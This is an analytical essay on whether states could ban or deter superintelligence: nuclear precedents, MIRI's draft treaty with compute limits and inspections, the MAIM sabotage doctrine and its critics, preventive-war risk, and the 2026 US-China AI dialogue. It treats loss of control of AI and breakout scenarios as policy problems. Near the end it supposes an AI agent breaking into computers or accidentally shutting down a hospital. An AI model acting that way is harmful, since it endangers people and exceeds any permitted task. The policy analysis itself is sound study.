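A leader who thinks dangerous AI is almost certain to cause disaster will hold back even if a rival will probably build it, but one who puts the chance at 25 per cent will hold back only if he trusts his rivals to do the same. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, according to Scher and colleagues. If leaders share his estimate, understanding the danger won't be enough to stop them, and they will also need a way to check what their rivals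 are doing.

North Korea is weak evidence that governments will recognise a suicidal project. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it has never used its nuclear weapons, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. But this shows only that North Korea avoided an act it knew to be suicidal. It built the weapons to make itself safer, and building them did not risk an accident that would kill everyone.

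Iran enriched uranium close to weapons grade but stopped short of building a bomb, which left it with something to bargain with. A government might do the same with AI, developing ever more capable systems while promising never to build a superintelligence. Nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before its makers lose control of it, whereas inspectors do know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs.

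The closest historical case is the American atomic bomb project, whose scientists worried that the first explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recount that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Those scientists had equations that could settle the question, but AI researchers have no comparable calculation, so two leaders could study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

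### Whether a coalition could deter the rest

Neither North Korea nor Iran has faced the kind of coalition that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. China and Russia voted for sanctions on North Korea but never enforced them as if their own survival were at stake. In September 2026, both opposed even reporting Iran to the Security Council. The major powers came closest to forming such a coalition against Iraq in the 1990s, but only after Iraq had lost a war.

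Major powers that feared for their own survival might cooperate more closely than they did over any of these countries. They would still have to convince the target state that it would be safe if it complied. A government that remembers what happened to Libya, and to the 2015 agreement with Iran, may want powerful AI because it doubts their promises.

The June 2025 attacks make Iran a less reassuring precedent than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. They showed that governments will use force to stop a dangerous technology, but inspectors lost track of much of Iran's enriched uranium, and a longer war followed. An attack on a data centre might leave similar doubts, because it would destroy the chips but the government might already have copied the model elsewhere. To be sure of stopping a dangerous model, the coalition might have to attack before training finished, when it would know least about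 what the model could do.

Critics of the nuclear precedent can also point to India, Pakistan and Israel. All three built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and nobody went to war to stop them. They had not violated the treaty, and they had support from powerful states. A future coalition could likewise be tempted to excuse a friendly government that refused to join a ban on superintelligence.

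Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity has managed nuclear proliferation fairly well, since there has been no large nuclear war. Some failures to prevent proliferation are tolerable because governments can deter a new nuclear state from using its weapons. A ban on superintelligence would have to work every time if a single failure would kill everyone. If ten states were tempted to break the ban and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

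Supporters of a ban can answer that the major powers tolerated these nuclear programmes because a few more bombs did not threaten their survival, and that they would be much stricter about superintelligence. That is plausible if their leaders believe superintelligence does threaten their survival, but the coalition would have to enforce a ban better than governments have ever enforced the NPT.

### A draft treaty and its enforcement

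A November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets out what a ban might require. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, and a technical body would handle inspections. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leave smaller ones alone.

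Any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors could use cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared work to check that nobody was training a forbidden model. In a bargain like the NPT's, members could keep running existing AI services and buy more chips under monitoring, while countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips and so would have a reason to join.

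Scher and colleagues think the agreement's restrictions on research would be feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Governments could interview researchers, track where they worked, and offer asylum to whistleblowers who exposed a secret project.

If one member suspected another, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council could then order an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council would have to agree by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence operations and giving them all of the technical body's information. Their governments might then know about a violation and still disagree about how to respond.

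Enforcement would normally start with diplomacy, trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time to try them, members could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber operations to seizing chips or destroying them by military force. Members could also act against countries that had never signed, so a state could not avoid enforcement by staying out of the treaty, as India and Pakistan did with the NPT. The draft justifies this as self-defence under the UN Charter. Many governments would dispute that, because the charter refers to an armed attack and training an AI model is not obviously one.

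The draft forbids members to use these actions to seize territory or overthrow a government. A country that attacks must say publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The Executive Council reviews the attack afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate if the attack meets the rules, though a member would find that promise hard to keep if the target were one of its own data centres.

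Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for their proposed agreement, which would also give up America's lead in AI and create surveillance powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They also acknowledge that a country might hide a project, or researchers might find a method that needs far less computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Checking what existing models are doing would also be harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

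They also acknowledge that the breakout time could be very short, because the world would keep its AI chips. Suppose a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s. On the earlier assumption about speed, it could do 10²⁶ FLOP of training, about five times the estimate for GPT-4, in

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 29 days

By comparison, negotiators wanted a breakout time of a year for Iran. Nobody knows whether 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for a superintelligence, or how much the government could achieve with methods it developed in secret. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but people would lose AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips because they think good monitoring and a real willingness to enforce the agreement would make up for the shorter warning.

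### A small state and a nuclear-armed rival

The draft treaty would work very differently against a small state than against the United States or China. A small state that defied both countries would struggle to get enough advanced chips or build a large data centre in secret. A coalition could sanction it, cut off its supplies or, as a last resort, attack the data centre.

North Korea would be the hardest small state to attack, so the coalition would have to rely mainly on denial, which would depend above all on China. If Chinese leaders believed that a North Korean data centre could kill them, they might enforce an embargo far more strictly than they have enforced UN sanctions.

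The methods used on North Korea hardly apply to China or the United States. China can veto UN sanctions and retaliate against export controls, and other countries have even less economic leverage over the United States. Either country could also respond to an attack with nuclear weapons. An agreement between them would have to work more like Cold War arms control, in which each side kept to the limits as long as it believed the other was doing so. The main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed development too.

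Leaders who accept that superintelligence could kill everyone may also come to accept almost any risk of war. Under the earlier test, an attack is worthwhile if *q* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. If a project has only a 1 per cent chance of producing a fatal superintelligence, an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it, and *L* is 100,000, the product is 500. That is far above the earlier invented cost of 200 for a war with North Korea in 2017. The same reasoning would justify attacking even when the evidence is very poor. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq no longer had, and a coalition that feared extinction would have a stronger reason to act on a mistaken suspicion.

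### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the United States and China can deter each other without a treaty. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers. If one country races to build a superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it loses control of the system or keeps control and uses it to dominate them. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and a government that expects sabotage will see no point in trying.

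Hendrycks and colleagues say that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the major powers. Their ladder of responses begins with spying and moves through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. It ends with wider hostilities, including threats to targets unconnected with AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a country could protect its project by burying the data centre, since construction would take three to five times as long and the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars.

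*Superintelligence Strategy* favours Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, over a voluntary moratorium. It argues that armed forces want some of the capabilities a moratorium would halt, and that neither side could verify that the other had stopped. It also opposes an American crash programme to achieve superintelligence first, because China could see the programme from satellites and would probably try to stop it.

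Hendrycks and colleagues want both countries to explain in advance which actions would provoke which responses, to keep the standoff from turning into a war. They propose building large data centres away from cities and opening them to inspection, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Both sides might also agree not to fortify their data centres, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. The researchers would withhold chips and models from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they consider less predictable, instead of relying on deterrence.

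Researchers at RAND doubt that such threats would be credible. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published a critique of MAIM in 2025, and one RAND author restates the main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The essay argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack.

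Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM has no obvious threshold for action, and this difference is serious. Radar can detect a missile launch as a single event, whereas AI development consists of many training runs and experiments, each only slightly more alarming than the last. North Korea took advantage of this kind of gradual progress for two decades. MAIM also requires a government to abandon work already under way, so it involves compellence as well as deterrence.

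Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI probably would not work. Rendall and his co-authors cite them to support the related point that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who co-wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, had argued in 2025 that spying might quickly erase any lead. If so, a government that expected to steal its rival's advances would have less reason to attack. They also expected that better methods would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, leaving no large data centre to sabotage.

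Another weakness is that sabotage may cost the target too little. Suppose that a project costs *K*, success is worth *G*, and a rival's sabotage has a chance *s* of stopping it. If the government loses only its investment when sabotage succeeds, it will be deterred only if

*s* > 1 − *K*/*G*

If success is worth 20 times the cost of the project, sabotage has to work more than 95 per cent of the time to deter it. Under mutual assured destruction, even a small chance of retaliation can deter, because the attacker could lose its whole country. A government can raise the penalty for an AI project by threatening other targets, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. In the same example, if the additional punishment is as large as the value of success and follows only when sabotage works, the required success rate falls to slightly less than half. But wider threats are less credible, because the threatened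 state could respond with nuclear weapons.

Defenders of MAIM can reply that it doesn't require attacks on hundreds of sites. A few well-placed spies or a successful cyberattack might be enough to delay a project, and governments already use both against each other. That makes covert sabotage a more credible threat than bombing. But it is less useful as a deterrent, because a target that thinks its project failed by accident has no reason to fear a second attempt. Iran, for example, kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet.

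*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American AI projects closely, because American security will probably not be good enough to keep Chinese spies out. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore see exactly what an American company was doing and not consider it a threat. Deterrence would then fail despite excellent intelligence, because the two sides disagreed about the danger.

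David Abecassis, one of the draft treaty's main authors, argued in April 2025 that MAIM would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. The treaty includes a numerical limit on training, inspectors to check it and a published list of responses, which are much of what critics find missing from MAIM. Its threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP also comes much earlier than MAIM's, since developers already use more than that for leading models. An early limit gives other countries more time to respond, but a violation would look less dangerous, so they might find it harder to justify an attack.

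MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what rivals might do than as a plan for preventing superintelligence. Its proposals for inspections and agreed signals would reduce the danger of a mistaken attack even if sabotage deterred nobody. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope the fear of sabotage will push governments towards verification, which would bring them closer to an arms-control agreement.

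### Whether fear of AI could start a war

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examined the risk of preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They set out the variables that shape this risk and applied them to three scenarios. They concluded that war is unlikely, but more likely if a country wants to preserve its own AGI monopoly than if it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one.

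A government that fears falling behind has an obvious motive to attack, but it would have to act on a forecast about a technology that might not work, against a rival at full strength. A country that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, and might expect it to make an attack easier. Nuclear history gives some support to the low overall estimate of the chance of an attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but the United States did not attack while it was the only country with the bomb.

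In this analysis, the risk of war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the paper, answered the question of whether the AI race makes war more likely with "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who want leaders to understand how powerful superintelligence would be so that they agree to a ban. Leaders who accept that it would be powerful but doubt that it would escape control may decide they must attack before a rival gets it. Persuading leaders of the danger may therefore make the world less safe unless there is also an agreement they can trust.

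Rendall and colleagues find reasons for and against expecting an attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely but also makes them careless about losing control of it. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and physical attacks could start a nuclear war. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because the leading chipmaker depends on the island, which China claims.

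RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States prepare for AGI without trying to stop it or win the race to it. They want the country to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The idea draws on the Cold War, when each superpower became less afraid of a surprise attack once it could survive one and retaliate. Likewise, a country that expects to survive its rival's progress has less reason to attack early. Mueller has also criticised MAIM, and the strategy avoids the critics' objections because it does not depend on a threat to bomb anyone.

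Rideout makes most sense if the danger is that a rival gains a military advantage. The United States would not have to know exactly how far China had got, and could take many of the steps without China's agreement. But resilience against an enemy's weapons offers little protection if the first superintelligence kills everyone, so a reader who accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's premise would regard Rideout as preparation for the wrong danger. Someone who shares Fearon's doubts might prefer it to a treaty that would require intrusive inspections and might lead to war.

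Rendall and his co-authors recommend less competition and more cooperation on safety. They argue that a country that races could lose, start a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They see little public evidence that China is racing towards superintelligence, and think American talk of a race could provoke one. They also point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips, which a government determined to win would be unlikely to do.

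One proposal is for countries to share methods for keeping AI under control, because all of them are in danger if any one of them loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, even though Soviet weapons were aimed at the United States. Sharing safety methods is cheaper than enforcing a treaty and requires less trust. But it would not stop a government that refuses to use the methods, and it assumes that researchers will find ones that work on a superintelligence.

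### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, both governments said they would start an official dialogue. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would work on a protocol to keep non-state actors from getting powerful models. This resembles the superpowers' cooperation on the NPT, when they found it easier to restrict other states than themselves.

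On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The name is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese version calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not say that China would adopt it.

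The White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the two governments would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other.

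Such a channel could prevent a war that neither side wanted. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, American officials could explain the mistake before China treated it as an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, gave VOA a similar example. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that both countries' leaders should quickly hear about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. But a government that had secretly sabotaged a rival's project would have a reason to lie, and the rival might not believe an honest denial.

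Chris McGuire, a former White House official, thinks these limited results may be about as much as relations between the United States and China allow. The United States is ahead in AI, and China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits that might lock in the other's advantage. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University had suggested keeping chip exports out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere. The next round of talks was due in November 2026, the same month the United States tightened its rules on rented computing and China threatened to retaliate. It is unclear whether that round took place.
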